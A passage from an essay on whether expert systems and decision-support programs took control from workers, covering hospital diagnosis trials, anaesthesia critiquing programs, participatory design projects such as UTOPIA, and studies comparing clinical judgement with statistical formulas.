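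The plan depends on the customer's words already having a definite meaning. A customer who says that the copies are coming out dirty could mean black spots, a streak down one side, a grey background or ink that rubs off on the fingers, and each of these may come from a different fault. The call-taker has to find out which it is from someone who may never have opened the machine. If the program's next question uses a technician's name for a part, the call-taker has to describe the part in terms the customer can follow. The customer may then answer with a story about what happened last week, and the call-taker has to decide whether that counts as a yes.

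Someone had to do this interpretation before the program was of much use. Whalen and Vinkhuyzen concluded that designers worried too much about how to divide tasks between the person and the machine. They thought the harder problem was to build tools that allow for the difference between how people act and how machines operate. Researchers who filmed Xerox's repair technicians using another expert system, Pride, also found that its designers had misjudged the technicians' work and the information they needed.

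According to these findings, the call-takers still needed skill, but the system wasn't designed to accommodate it. This differs from the simplest version of the charge, in which a program takes over the skilled part of a job and leaves the dull part. An employer who regards call-taking as data entry has little reason to train call-takers or pay them for their skill.

In *Conceptions of the Social that Stand Behind Artificial Intelligence Decision Making* (2006), John Monberg argues that expert systems were meant to transfer control of knowledge from workers to managers. He quotes an executive at the computer maker NCR who said in 1990 of Cyc, a very large expert system, that with such software "lightly trained people can be made more productive". The remark is fair evidence that employers hoped to manage with less training. But the executive didn't mention control, and workers with little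 training might welcome the help.

Close study of telephone calls can reveal parts of people's work that a job description leaves out, but it can't establish how often the call-takers reached the right diagnosis or whether they would have done better without the program. The best quantitative evidence on these questions comes from hospitals.

### Junior doctors and abdominal pain

Sudden abdominal pain is hard to diagnose because appendicitis, which needs an operation quickly, can look much like a pain that will pass by itself. From the early 1970s, a group at Leeds led by the surgeon F. T. de Dombal developed a program to help with the diagnosis. It used Bayes's theorem, a formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, to compare a new patient with the records of earlier ones. The program had no if-then rules, so it was not an expert system in the strict sense, but it had the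 same purpose as MYCIN and, unlike MYCIN, went into everyday use in some hospitals.

*Computer-aided Diagnosis of Acute Abdominal Pain* (de Dombal, Leaper and colleagues, 1972) reported that the program correctly diagnosed 91.8% of 304 patients in the original trial, compared with 79.6% for the most senior doctor to see each patient.

*Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) describes a later trial of the program in eight British centres with more than 250 doctors, most of them fairly junior. The trial covered 4,075 patients before the program was introduced and 12,662 afterwards. For each patient, the doctor filled in a standard form about the symptoms and the examination. The doctor or an assistant could then enter the answers into a small computer, which compared them with data on 6,000 patients from 13 countries.

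| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor's diagnosis correct | 45.6% | 65.3% |
| Diagnosis correct after tests and consultation | 57.9% | 74.2% |
| Appendix already burst at operation, among patients with appendicitis | 23.7% | 11.5% |
| Decisions that dangerously delayed surgery or otherwise put a life at risk | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Deaths | 1.20% | 0.92% |

The fall in deaths could easily be due to chance, but the other improvements are too large for that. The number of needless operations, in which surgeons opened a patient's abdomen and found nothing that required urgent surgery, also fell from 313 a year to 174.

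The doctors continued to make the decisions throughout the trial. Where the trial encouraged them to consult the computer, they had its answer in about three quarters of cases, and in many of these a research assistant had operated it for them. The few doctors who were hostile to it ignored it. Of the 76 users who answered a survey, nearly a third complained that the system took too long when they were busy, and four disapproved of it on principle, but 94% thought it should be more widely available.

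Adams and colleagues worried that doctors might "fall under the spell" of the computer and stop making their own decisions. They believed this had not happened, but their figures can't really establish it, because the study did not separately measure what doctors did when the program was wrong. More recent experiments on reliance have measured this.

### The program, the form or the feedback?

It is unclear whether the computer caused the improvement. In four of the hospitals, Adams and colleagues divided 112 doctors into groups. All the doctors used the form. Some also used the computer, some received regular feedback on how often their diagnoses had been right, and some had both.

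With the paper form alone, the accuracy of first diagnoses rose from 45.7% to 56.7%. With the form and the computer it reached 64.8%, and with feedback as well it was at least 68% in every hospital. By these figures, the form added 11 percentage points and the computer another 8, but in the trial's own statistical analysis the two contributed about equally.

A form can help simply by reminding a tired junior doctor to ask about everything that might matter. Some of the improvement also came from doctors leaving fewer diagnoses blank once the system was in place, since the trial counted a blank as an error.

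Graham Sutton gave the computer much less credit. In *Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (1989), he reviewed the earlier trials and found many of them badly designed and selectively reported. He accepted that patients had done better, but attributed much of the improvement to the forms and some to feedback. He then tested two versions of the program on 6,962 cases from three Scottish hospitals and reported the results in *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?* (1989). One version was right 48–59% of the time and the other 56–62%, while the doctors were right 65% of the time. He concluded that programs of this type had no useful role in diagnosing abdominal pain.

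The numbers do not fully support that conclusion. A program that is less accurate than a doctor can still be useful if it makes different mistakes, because a disagreement gives the doctor a reason to look again. Critics of the Scottish study also pointed out that doctors there had made poor use of both the forms and the computer. At some other hospitals, the rates of needless operations and burst appendices drifted back towards their old levels when the computer was unavailable, even though doctors still filled in the forms. This suggests that the computer contributed something, if only by keeping people interested.

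Which of these produced the results matters for the question of control, because a doctor who fills in a form still makes the diagnosis, while feedback requires somebody to record how often each doctor is wrong. The trial used this record for teaching, but a hospital could use it to decide whom to promote, and then Winograd's worry about doctors working to score well on the measure would apply.

Most hospitals did not keep the system long enough for this to matter. Clyma and Lancaster (1993) reported in *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain* that seven health districts in the north-west of England introduced it on trial in 1987, and only two still used it routinely after twelve months. Doctors had to record everything twice, once on paper and once on a slow machine. It is hard to say that a program controlled people who could abandon it within a year because it was a nuisance. But doctors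 have unusual power at work, and a clerk or a machine operator usually can't abandon a system this way.

### What operators do when a plant runs itself

For *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988), Shoshana Zuboff studied people with less power through long periods of observation and interviews in paper mills and offices. She contrasted two ways of introducing computers. A firm can automate, using the machine to do what people did and replacing skilled workers with less skilled ones. It can also "informate", her word for using the information the machine produces to help workers understand and improve the process. The same equipment allows both, because a computer that controls a process also records what is happening in it.

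In the mills, operators who used to judge pulp by touch and smell now worked in control rooms, reading figures from a screen. They could no longer use a skill that had taken years to learn, and they needed a more abstract one to work out what was happening in a vat they couldn't see. Zuboff thought they would develop the new skill only where managers trained them and let them act on what they learned. Managers were often reluctant to do this, because their own authority rested partly on knowing things that the workers did not.

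In *Beyond Mechanization* (1984), Larry Hirschhorn explains why automated plants need such workers. He describes a pulp factory where the control system handled routine variations and the operators spent their time on "second-order work", dealing with problems that nobody had planned for. Parts wear out, raw materials vary, people make mistakes, and the plant changes. Designers can program responses to the faults they expect, so the faults that reach the operators are mainly unexpected ones. An operator who has learned only to watch the dials will be badly prepared for them.

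Neither author was writing mainly about expert systems, and case studies can't show how common each outcome was. Their arguments better explain what automation needs than what employers will do. In *Work Transformed* (1984), Harley Shaiken reviewed a generation of automation in American industry and concluded that managers had mostly used it to extend their own power, although they could have used the same technology to give shop-floor workers more information and more say. A plant may run better with skilled operators, but a manager with what Feenberg calls operational autonomy can still decide to do without them.

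### Did the work have to be narrowed first?

Athanasiou thought much of the damage happened before a program was installed. The expert systems of the time worked only in what AI researchers called microworlds, small technical fields without the ambiguity of ordinary social life. Most work has some of that ambiguity, so an employer who wanted to use such programs widely would first have to rearrange the work into "piles of predictable little microworlds".

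He compared this with the methods of Frederick Taylor, who timed factory workers' movements so that managers could redesign jobs to require less skill. Taylor's followers missed what Athanasiou called "implicit skills", such as a machinist's habit of easing the pressure on a lathe when an uneven casting comes down the line. Such skills don't appear in the job description, but production would stop without them. The call-takers' efforts to understand their customers are a very good example of these skills, although Athanasiou was writing well before Whalen and Vinkhuyzen published their study.

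The best support for his argument came from Frederick Hayes-Roth, chief scientist of the expert-systems company Teknowledge, who had written that the first sign of machines displacing professionals would be the standardisation of the professionals' methods. Hayes-Roth also wrongly predicted fully automated air-traffic control by 2000, but he presumably knew what his company's programs required of customers.

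The evidence supports Athanasiou's description better than it supports his alarm. Digital did have to agree on standard configurations, and the hospitals did reduce the examination of a patient to a fixed list of items. But that list seems to have helped patients at least as much as the computer did. Narrowing the work helped inexperienced doctors, who had been leaving things out, and they could still notice something that wasn't on the form. The form would have been more worrying if nobody had been able to act on anything else. Language models also need much less standardization than rule-based programs did, so an employer who narrows a job today can't as easily claim that the machine requires it.

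### Skill, discretion and a say in the design

The claim that expert systems took control from the people who worked with them does not hold up well in general, although parts of it do. The evidence on skill is mixed. XCON took over a task that had belonged to the technical editors, and Zuboff's mill operators lost the use of knowledge they had spent years acquiring. But the junior doctors made better diagnoses, and the call-takers needed more skill than the design allowed for. Adams and colleagues measured how doctors performed with help available, so we don't know whether the doctors would have become worse at working without it. Skill can fade slowly, and better results may hide the loss for a long time.

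The hospital trial is clearly evidence against the critics on discretion, since doctors could use the program, disagree with its advice or leave it switched off. It is also easy to exaggerate how free people were before expert systems. John Sviokla's *A Field-Based Investigation into the Effect of Expert System Use* (1989) examines MUDMAN, an expert system that the oil services firm Baroid used to manage drilling mud, the fluid that clears rock from a well and controls the pressure in it. Even before MUDMAN, the engineer on the rig worked to a plan agreed with the customer. If something went seriously wrong, the problem could go up the chain of command almost at once, to the field office, the district office and the laboratories in Houston.

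MUDMAN analysed the engineer's readings and came with electronic mail and a database of results, which could let the office see more of what happened on the rig. Baroid's brochure described it as working with the engineer, but the company charged customers about $350 a day for it, the same as for an engineer. Nobody can tell from staff numbers alone whether MUDMAN put people out of work, because Baroid lost about half its employees between 1981 and 1985, when the oil industry collapsed. Sviokla also had to reconstruct how people had worked before MUDMAN from documents and 25 interviews, because every site that was going to use the program already had it.

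The critics' case is strongest on who took part in the design. Knowledge engineers consulted Digital's technical editors at length, but only as sources of rules. In Polit's account, managers, engineers and researchers decided what to build and who should pay for it. The designers of the call-takers' program also seem to have spent little time listening to calls.

Yoon and Guimaraes (1995), in *Assessing Expert Systems Impact on Users' Jobs*, offer some evidence that an expert system's effect on users' jobs depends partly on their involvement in developing it. They studied 69 systems developed through an IBM centre in California and measured changes in eleven aspects of users' jobs, including the skills required, job security and freedom in how to do the work. User involvement was one of the factors that mattered most, along with the importance and difficulty of the problem and the quality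 of the expert who supplied the knowledge. The data came from a single company, and managers who consult their staff about software may also treat them better in other ways. But if the effect on jobs varied with how a firm ran the project, Reed was wrong to treat more management control as the purpose of the technology, and Feenberg was closer to the truth in treating it as a choice for the firm.

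## What do systems that leave interpretation to their users look like?

Some builders of medical programs came to share part of the critics' complaint. In the early 1980s Perry Miller, a doctor and computer scientist at Yale, developed a program called ATTENDING that left the first decision to the doctor. An anaesthetist described a patient and an anaesthetic plan, and the program commented on the plan. In *Medical Plan-Analysis*, Miller (1983) argued that programs which simulate a doctor's decision-making in effect tell doctors how to practise medicine.

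### One patient, two programs

An anaesthetist using ATTENDING chose from menus covering the patient's details, the operation, any drugs to give beforehand, the drug to put the patient to sleep, the method of inserting a breathing tube and the drugs to keep the patient asleep. Rennels and Miller (1988), in *Artificial Intelligence Research in Anesthesia and Intensive Care*, explain that the program held a network in which each link stood for an action, such as giving a particular drug, and a complete plan was a route through the network. Each link had a list of risks for different kinds of patient. The program followed the doctor's route, looked up its risks, compared it with other routes and adjusted the comparison using rules about the particular case. It then assembled a discussion in English.

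In one example, a man with severe asthma needs an operation and may have low blood volume. The doctor proposes to anaesthetise him with thiopental.

A program that answers would take the man's details and print an instruction. M. J. Harrison and F. Johnson had written one for anaesthetists that worked roughly this way. It had about a thousand rules, most of which linked one fact about a patient to one recommendation, such as "avoid vasopressors" (drugs that raise blood pressure). For the man with asthma, such rules might produce "avoid thiopental" and "use ketamine". Users had to sort out any contradictory recommendations.

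ATTENDING's comment on the same plan warned that thiopental might tighten an asthmatic's airways, and might lower his blood pressure if he was short of blood. It then described ketamine as an alternative that supports blood pressure and opens the airways, but left the choice to the doctor.

Both programs could contain the same medical knowledge. If the doctor then finds that the man has lost hardly any blood, ATTENDING's comment lets the doctor drop one of the two objections and consider the other alone. But the instruction "use ketamine" doesn't show that it depended partly on blood loss, unless the doctor asks for the rules behind it.

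But ATTENDING left less to the doctor than this suggests. Its designers had decided which plans appeared on the menus, which risks counted and when to mention an alternative. The comment on the asthma case lists two risks of thiopental and two advantages of ketamine, but none of ketamine's several drawbacks. A tired doctor could easily read it as a recommendation to use ketamine.

A later program, VQ-ATTENDING, commented on the settings of breathing machines and stated the treatment goals it assumed. In one example, a patient has dangerously little oxygen in the blood and raised pressure inside the skull. The doctor proposes to leave the oxygen supply at 60% and slightly increase the pressure that keeps the lungs open. The program's comment first lists the goals in order of priority, which are to get enough oxygen into the blood and to avoid the harm that too much oxygen or pressure can do.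 It then suggests trying pure oxygen for a while, because more pressure in the lungs might worsen the pressure in the skull.

MYCIN's experts had mixed their views about which mistakes were worse into the certainty factors, where a doctor could not see them. VQ-ATTENDING printed at least some such views, so a doctor with different priorities could notice the disagreement. Rennels and Miller did not settle what the program should do then, though they thought it might comment on the doctor's goals as well as the settings.

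Perry Miller's group used ATTENDING experimentally to teach trainee anaesthetists. None of the systems Rennels and Miller surveyed was in clinical use in 1988, so there is no evidence that ATTENDING's comments helped patients.

### The "Greek Oracle"

Randolph Miller, who had worked on the diagnostic program INTERNIST-1 since he was a medical student, reached a similar view. In *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, Miller and Masarie (1990) blamed early developers, including themselves, for being too ambitious about what a diagnostic program should do. In the "Greek Oracle" model, the doctor enters the facts of the case and waits for the program to give a diagnosis.

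Randolph Miller (2010), in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*, recalls that one INTERNIST-1 consultation took a doctor 60 to 90 minutes. The doctor had to translate the case into the program's vocabulary of 5,000 findings, type it in and watch the program work. The doctor's own knowledge went mostly unused, although Miller remarks that few clinicians lose all their diagnostic ability when they meet a difficult case.

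He and Fred Masarie turned the same medical knowledge into Quick Medical Reference (QMR), a set of tools for desktop computers. A doctor could ask which diseases resemble gout, or which findings best support a suspicion of lupus, and get a reply within seconds. A doctor who entered fever, a particular heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low red-cell count got a ranked list of 135 possibilities, with a slow infection of the heart's lining at the top.

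The doctor could also propose that infection as a diagnosis and ask QMR to criticise it. The program then listed the findings the diagnosis explained, the expected findings the patient did not have, and the unchecked findings that would help to confirm it. This is close to what ATTENDING did for treatment.

QMR had few paying customers. Alper (2006), who worked on it as a practising doctor, says in *Are Medical Decision Support Systems Helpful?* that several hundred physicians subscribed in its best years. Entering a case still took a long time, and doctors needed up to six months to become skilful at functions such as criticising a diagnosis. Alper thought it ironic that a tool meant to improve on the brain took so much mental effort to use. A drug-information company bought the program, found the research expensive to keep up, and issued the last update in 2001.

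His account supports a common objection to these designs, that busy people want a plain answer. But doctors may have avoided QMR because of the typing and the mediocre results, whatever they thought of the division of labour. Lovis, in *Health, Digital Health and Decision Support*, cites a comparison of QMR and three rival programs on 105 cases, in which the proportion of correct diagnoses ranged from 52% to 71%.

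Language models have largely removed the typing problem. A doctor can now describe a patient and a plan in ordinary words and ask for the strongest objections to it, without learning a vocabulary of 5,000 findings. The doctor can just as easily ask the same model what to do, so whether the old objection applies now depends on what people choose to ask for.

The idea behind the newer programs spread. According to *Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Berner, 2007), designers stopped trying to supply "the answer" and expected users to filter out wrong or useless information. Hospital ordering systems now constantly display comments on doctors' decisions, such as warnings that two drugs interact. The mildest kind of comment is an abnormal laboratory result printed in red, which *Reasons For Physicians Not Adopting Clinical Decision Support Systems* classes as passive because the doctor doesn't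 have to respond.

Most warnings demand more than that. A program that comments on everything leaves the decision to the doctor but uses up attention the doctor needs to decide well. Lovis cites an international study in which half the doctors called the number of alerts a major problem, although most found the alerts useful. He also cites a comparison of two commercial systems for hospital patients, in which one raised 94% fewer alerts than the other. About 84% of the alerts from the system with fewer alerts were correct, compared with under 4% from the other.

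### When should the comment come?

ATTENDING and QMR's critique function both responded only after the doctor had committed to a judgement. *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, an experiment published in 2015, gives some reason to doubt that this is the best time to offer help. In it, 297 general practitioners diagnosed nine simulated patients over the internet. One group saw a list of possible diagnoses before gathering further information. Another group gave a diagnosis first and then saw which other diagnoses they could not yet rule out. A third group had no help.

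The early list raised accuracy by 6 percentage points. The late comments had no clear effect, which fits the researchers' suspicion that doctors tend not to take advice once they favour a diagnosis. Compared with the unaided group, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.31 times as high with the early list and 1.10 times as high with the late comments. The margins of error overlap a good deal, so the trial doesn't prove that late comments are useless. But it suggests that designers who want to leave interpretation to doctors might do better to offer possibilities before the doctors settle on one. The early list didn't recommend a diagnosis, so the doctors still had to work out which possibility fitted.

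The computer scientist Tim Miller proposed a general version of this in *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). Many systems give a recommendation and explain it, which leaves the person to accept or reject it. In what he calls evaluative AI, the person chooses which options to consider, and the system sets out the evidence for and against each. For the man with asthma, an evaluative tool would list the drawbacks of ketamine next to those of thiopental. It would do the same for a third drug if the doctor asked about one, and it would not need to rank the drugs.

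Thao Le, Tim Miller and colleagues tested a tool of this kind in *Towards the New XAI* (2024). People who used the tool made more accurate decisions than people who received recommendations. They relied less on the system when it was wrong, but were also slightly more likely to ignore it when it was right.

In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025), Leon Reicherts, Zelun Tony Zhang and colleagues tried something closer to ATTENDING. Participants making investment decisions used one AI system that recommended what to do and another that built on reasons they had written down. The system that built on their reasons fitted better into their thinking and led to slightly better results, but the one that made recommendations took less effort and gave them more new ideas.

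These results are encouraging but modest. Both experiments used tasks in which the participants had little to lose, and neither shows how a doctor would behave at the end of a night shift. Users also have to make an extra effort, which may be worthwhile for an unusual or serious case but is probably a waste of time for a routine one in which the system is nearly always right.

### Newspaper workers design their own tools

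In all these systems, the designers decided what the user could interpret. A group of Scandinavian researchers and trade unionists wanted users to take part in that decision. In *News from Nowhere*, Stewart-Halevy traces their approach to 1970, when computer scientists and workers began to study the effects of automation in four Norwegian and Swedish metal factories.

The best-known project, UTOPIA, ran from 1981 to 1986 and dealt with newspaper production. Its name is a Swedish acronym for training, technology and products from a skilled worker's perspective. Computers were taking over typesetting and page layout, and many graphic workers had lost their jobs. According to the project's research programme, as described in *Designing Democracy* (Lundin, 2005), unions had tried during the 1970s to negotiate over how employers used new equipment, but found that the equipment often ruled out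 what they wanted, so they decided to develop their own alternative.

About 15 people worked on the project, led by Pelle Ehn at the Swedish Centre for Working Life. They included computer scientists from Stockholm and Aarhus as well as graphic workers. The Nordic Graphic Workers' Union appointed a group of representatives from four countries to follow the work. The team also worked with Liber, a state-owned company that was developing a system for processing text and images, and with two newspapers, *Aftonbladet* and *Information*.

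In a laboratory in Stockholm, workers and researchers tried out ways to lay out pages on a screen. Much of the equipment did not exist yet. According to Bauhaus Dessau, they simulated screens with slide shows, and designers and future users worked through layout tasks together on prototypes, some of them made of cardboard.

A mock-up lets people contribute knowledge that they could not put into a specification. Suppose a page-maker lays out an ordinary evening's pages on a mock-up and finds that she can't see the whole page while she trims a photograph. She may never have thought of this as a requirement, because with paper she could always see the whole page. Winograd and Flores would call this a breakdown, and a breakdown with a cardboard screen does little harm. A knowledge engineer would have asked her for her layout rules so that a program could apply them. In UTOPIA, the computer was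 to handle the text and images while page-makers went on deciding what a good page looked like.

In 1983 the project published requirement specifications listing what workers should demand when an employer introduced new technology. Local unions used them in negotiations. The specifications may have been more useful than any software, because a union could take them to an employer that was buying its technology from another supplier.

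The project greatly influenced design research, where user participation became the defining feature of a Scandinavian school. Its effect on newspapers is harder to judge. Lundin cites an observer who noted in 1990 that Swedish graphic workers had kept their occupations to a much greater extent than those in English-speaking countries. But Swedish unions were already much stronger, and that alone might explain the difference. The researchers called UTOPIA a "single demonstration example" and warned that a lack of cooperation between unions could end the hope of anything more.

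UTOPIA also depended on unusually favourable conditions. A public research centre supplied most of the money, a state-owned firm was willing to build the system, *Aftonbladet* was a Social Democratic paper and *Information* belonged to its staff. A 1976 law had given Swedish employees a right to take part in company decisions. Most workplaces lack these advantages. Defenders can fairly reply that the project needed somebody with bargaining power and a reason to use it, and that a hospital or city government buying software has plenty of power over suppliers. It is less certain that it has a reason to use that power on behalf of its nurses or clerks.

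There was also a difficulty within the workforce, because a journalist can lay out a page once it is on a screen. Designing the system to protect the graphic workers' skill therefore also meant deciding which employees would do the layout, and a union of graphic workers had an interest in the outcome.

### Machine tools for machinists

In Britain, Howard Rosenbrock and Mike Cooley tried to do something similar in engineering. Rosenbrock was a professor of control engineering in Manchester. Cooley had designed aircraft equipment at Lucas Aerospace, where he was a leading trade unionist. Cooley argued that engineers call a design scientific only if it is predictable, repeatable and measurable, and that these requirements tend to exclude judgement, imagination and a feel for the work.

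Rosenbrock's project at the University of Manchester Institute of Science and Technology aimed to develop a computer-controlled manufacturing system whose operators would not be subordinate to the machines. Rosenbrock thought computers could give machinists more to decide, whereas David Noble had argued that numerical control took decisions away from them.

A larger European project took up the idea in the later 1980s. Rauner and his colleagues, who worked on its theory, described technology as shaped by both social purposes and technical possibilities. According to CORDIS, the European Union's research database, the project's partners linked personal computers across a factory so that a small group of workers could program machines, plan jobs and check quality on the shop floor. They also built a sketching program that let people draw a part by hand, discuss it and send the result to the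 computer-aided design system. In a conventional arrangement, the design office would finish the drawing before anyone on the shop floor saw it.

The partners demonstrated a group of computer-controlled lathes at a Rolls-Royce plant, a small unit making electrical connectors at a factory near Portsmouth, and the scheduling and sketching programs at the University of Bremen. Several of the firms expected to sell products and services during 1990 that were based on the work.

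CORDIS describes the approach as proven, but this is the project's summary of its own success and contains no figures for output, cost or sales. CORDIS also warns that a company installing such a system for the first time needs significant changes in its organisation, culture, training and finance, which is a serious objection for a small firm. Conventional systems make such demands too, as Digital found when it had to train staff to maintain XCON. The demands of a human-centred system are easier to see because the buyer has to accept them at the beginning.

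### People on the receiving end

Doctors, page-makers and machinists all use the systems that affect their work. People who apply for a benefit usually don't use the program that assesses their application, so improving the official's screen may not help them. Designers of contestable systems try to give such people a way to dispute a result. *Contestable AI by Design* (2022), by Kars Alfrink and colleagues, collects the main features of these systems, including explanations, tools that let outsiders examine the system and a way to request human review.

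Suppose a city's program flags a woman's claim for housing benefit because another adult lives at her address, and it treats them as a couple when he is actually her lodger. A contestable system would tell her that the shared address caused the flag, let her explain why they share it, and send her reply to an official who can change the result. It would also count successful objections, so that if many involved lodgers, the city would know that the rule needed changing. The law gives some people a right to part of this, but it is hard to object to a decision if nobody can say which fact mattered.

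The weakness of this approach is that it puts work on the person with the least time and information. Someone who needs the money this week may not appeal, and a system that draws few objections can look fair when people have given up. Contestability therefore works better when people also have some influence over the rules before anyone applies them.

*Imagining New Futures Beyond Predictive Systems in Child Welfare* (2022), by Logan Stapleton and colleagues, describes design workshops about programs that American agencies use to predict which children are at risk. The participants were people affected by the child welfare system and people who worked in it. Many feared that the programs would make existing problems worse. They suggested using data to support families instead, and some of their proposals involved little or no technology.

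An agency that has already bought a prediction program can hold a workshop like this and then carry on as planned. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on American urban programmes, placed consultation on a middle rung because officials can listen without acting. Her point applies to algorithms with little change. A reasonable test is whether the participants could have stopped the project or changed its purpose. UTOPIA's union members could at least take their specifications into a negotiation, whereas a parent at a workshop normally has nothing to bargain with.

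### What "human-centred" leaves out

Cooley and Rosenbrock's term "human-centred" now appears in university courses, company research programmes and European policy. In *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, Guest (2025) argues that the term does not identify a special kind of AI. She defines AI as any relationship in which an artefact appears to do some of people's mental work, so people are always part of it, as users or as the hidden workers who prepare data and correct outputs. She thinks the term can distract from those people.

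She also finds that the label covers aims that do not obviously fit together. Supporters say they want to enhance human skills without displacing them, but they also judge machines by comparing them with human performance. That comparison suits an employer who wants to replace workers, because it measures how well the machine does the job alone.

Guest proposes asking what a tool does to the people who use it. It may replace some mental work harmlessly, enhance their abilities, or displace a skill they needed to keep or acquire. An adult who can already add loses nothing by using a calculator, but a child who uses one to avoid learning to add misses a skill they need. Guest's definition of AI is so broad that it includes alarm clocks. She is also too dismissive when she says that chatbot users contribute only the input, since many also set the problem and check the result. But her question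 is more useful than the label "AI", because the same design can have opposite effects on different people.

An experienced anaesthetist who had thought out a plan could use ATTENDING's comments on it to catch an oversight. A trainee could instead use the program as an oracle, by entering any plan, waiting for it to name a better drug and copying that down.

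## Do formal rules judge better than people?

A trainee who copies down whatever drug the program names may still benefit the patient, if the program chooses better than the trainee would. Psychologists started comparing people with formulas long before anyone built an expert system, and most of their findings go against the critics.

### Meehl's comparison

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, addressed the fairly narrow question of whether clinicians or statisticians predict correctly more often from the same facts. For example, a parole board may know a prisoner's age, record and test scores, and want to know whether he will offend again if released. A clinician reads the file and forms an impression. A statistician puts the same facts into a fixed formula, or looks up how often similar prisoners have reoffended.

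In the oldest study he found, from 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 facts that might affect how a parolee in Illinois would do, such as his age and whether he had ever held a job, and counted how many were in each man's favour. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports that only one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. When Burgess's method predicted a violation, it was right 51% of the time. One prison psychiatrist matched that figure and another was right 30% of the time, and neither made a prediction for every man.

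Extra information did not help the clinicians as much as one would expect. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes a 1943 study of counsellors who predicted students' first-year college grades. The counsellors had each student's school record, an aptitude score, personality tests and an eight-page form about home and hobbies, and they interviewed the student. An equation using only the school record and the aptitude score did about as well as the counsellors for women and better for men.

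Meehl had about 20 such studies in 1954. In 2000 William Grove and four colleagues published a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, that covered 136. The formula was clearly more accurate in 63, the two methods were roughly equal in 65, and the clinicians were clearly more accurate in 8. "Clearly" meant a gap about as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. Grove found no field in which clinicians did well, because the eight exceptions had nothing obvious in common. The clinicians' experience also made little difference to their accuracy.

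Grove and Meehl think the ties should count for the formula because it usually costs less. That is reasonable for a hospital with a limited budget, but a tie is not evidence that formulas judge better. In *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, the philosophers Bishop and Trout make the more careful claim that, given the same evidence, formulas predict social outcomes at least as reliably as experts, and typically more reliably.

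### Knowing how to add

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that the formula doesn't even have to be a good one. A linear model multiplies each fact by a weight and adds up the results. Statisticians normally choose the weights that best fit past cases, but Dawes examined models whose weights were chosen more crudely, such as by putting the facts on a common scale and weighting them all equally.

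One of his examples was the psychology department at the University of Oregon, where the staff rated graduate students some time after admitting them. An equally weighted sum of test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college had a correlation of 0.48 with those later ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The admissions committee's own ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the later ones.

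Dawes also described experiments in which researchers built models of human judges. In one, 80 students at the University of Illinois predicted other students' grades from ten facts about each, and their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the real grades. The researchers then worked out how much weight each judge had tended to give each fact and used a formula with those weights to make the predictions, which raised the average correlation to 0.50. Random weights gave 0.51, provided that each fact counted in the right direction, and equal weights gave 0.60.

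The judges therefore knew which facts were good signs and which were bad, but their judgement of how much each fact mattered added nothing. MYCIN's builders similarly found that small changes to the certainty factors made little difference to its advice.

Dawes thought experts were good at knowing what to look for. In a study of Hodgkin's disease, specialists described biopsies from 193 patients and also gave each an overall rating of severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the specialists' descriptions did. The trick, Dawes wrote with a colleague, was to "know what variables to look at and then know how to add". To illustrate the first skill, he used the Dreyfus brothers' favourite example, the chess master who sees which moves deserve attention. Unlike them, he thought a formula should then combine what the expert had noticed.

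### Why a fixed rule wins

A formula built from a judge's own weights can beat the judge because it applies them in the same way every day. Suppose a tutor selects students using an exam mark and a reference, each scored out of 10. The two matter equally for how students later do, and on average over the year the tutor gives them equal weight. But on Monday, after a complaint about falling standards, she gives the exam 80% of the weight, and on Thursday, after meeting a dull student with excellent marks, she gives the reference 80%. Each day she sees two applicants and can take one.

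| | Exam | Reference | Tutor's score that day | Fixed formula (half each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (Monday) | 9 | 3 | 7.8 | 6.0 |
| Ben (Monday) | 5 | 9 | 5.8 | 7.0 |
| Cal (Thursday) | 4 | 8 | 7.2 | 6.0 |
| Dee (Thursday) | 9 | 5 | 5.8 | 7.0 |

The tutor takes Ana and Cal. If she had applied her own average policy to every applicant, she would have taken Ben and Dee, who are likely to do better. Real judges are rarely this erratic, so their average policies outperform them by less. Changing the weights would help her only if the changes reflected something true about the applicants, for instance if she knew that Thursday's exam marks were unreliable.

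Formulas also take account of base rates, meaning how common an outcome is before anyone looks at the individual. Suppose that 10 of 100 parolees reoffended. Eight of those 10 had done badly in an interview, but so had 18 of the other 90. A psychiatrist who remembers that most reoffenders interviewed badly may expect the next parolee who does so to reoffend. But only 8 of the 26 parolees who interviewed badly (31%) reoffended.

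Recht gives a mathematical reason why statistics should win. Take all the people who look identical on the recorded facts, and let *q* be the share of them who have the outcome. If a forecaster gives each of them the probability *p*, the average squared error is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²,

which is smallest when *p* = *q*. If 7 in 10 such students pass, a forecast of 0.7 has an average error of 0.21, while a bolder forecast of 0.9 has an error of 0.25. So once everyone agrees to score predictions by their average success on a fixed list of outcomes, the best prediction is simply a rate. Recht calls this "metrical determinism" and describes the contest as rigged.

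This explains a lot, but it didn't guarantee the results. The proof assumes the forecaster already knows the rates, while real formulas have to estimate them from old records. In most of the 136 studies, the clinicians also had facts the formula lacked, so they could have won. Recht's point applies more to what the comparison leaves out, since many decisions don't come with a short list of outcomes.

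### MYCIN against the specialists

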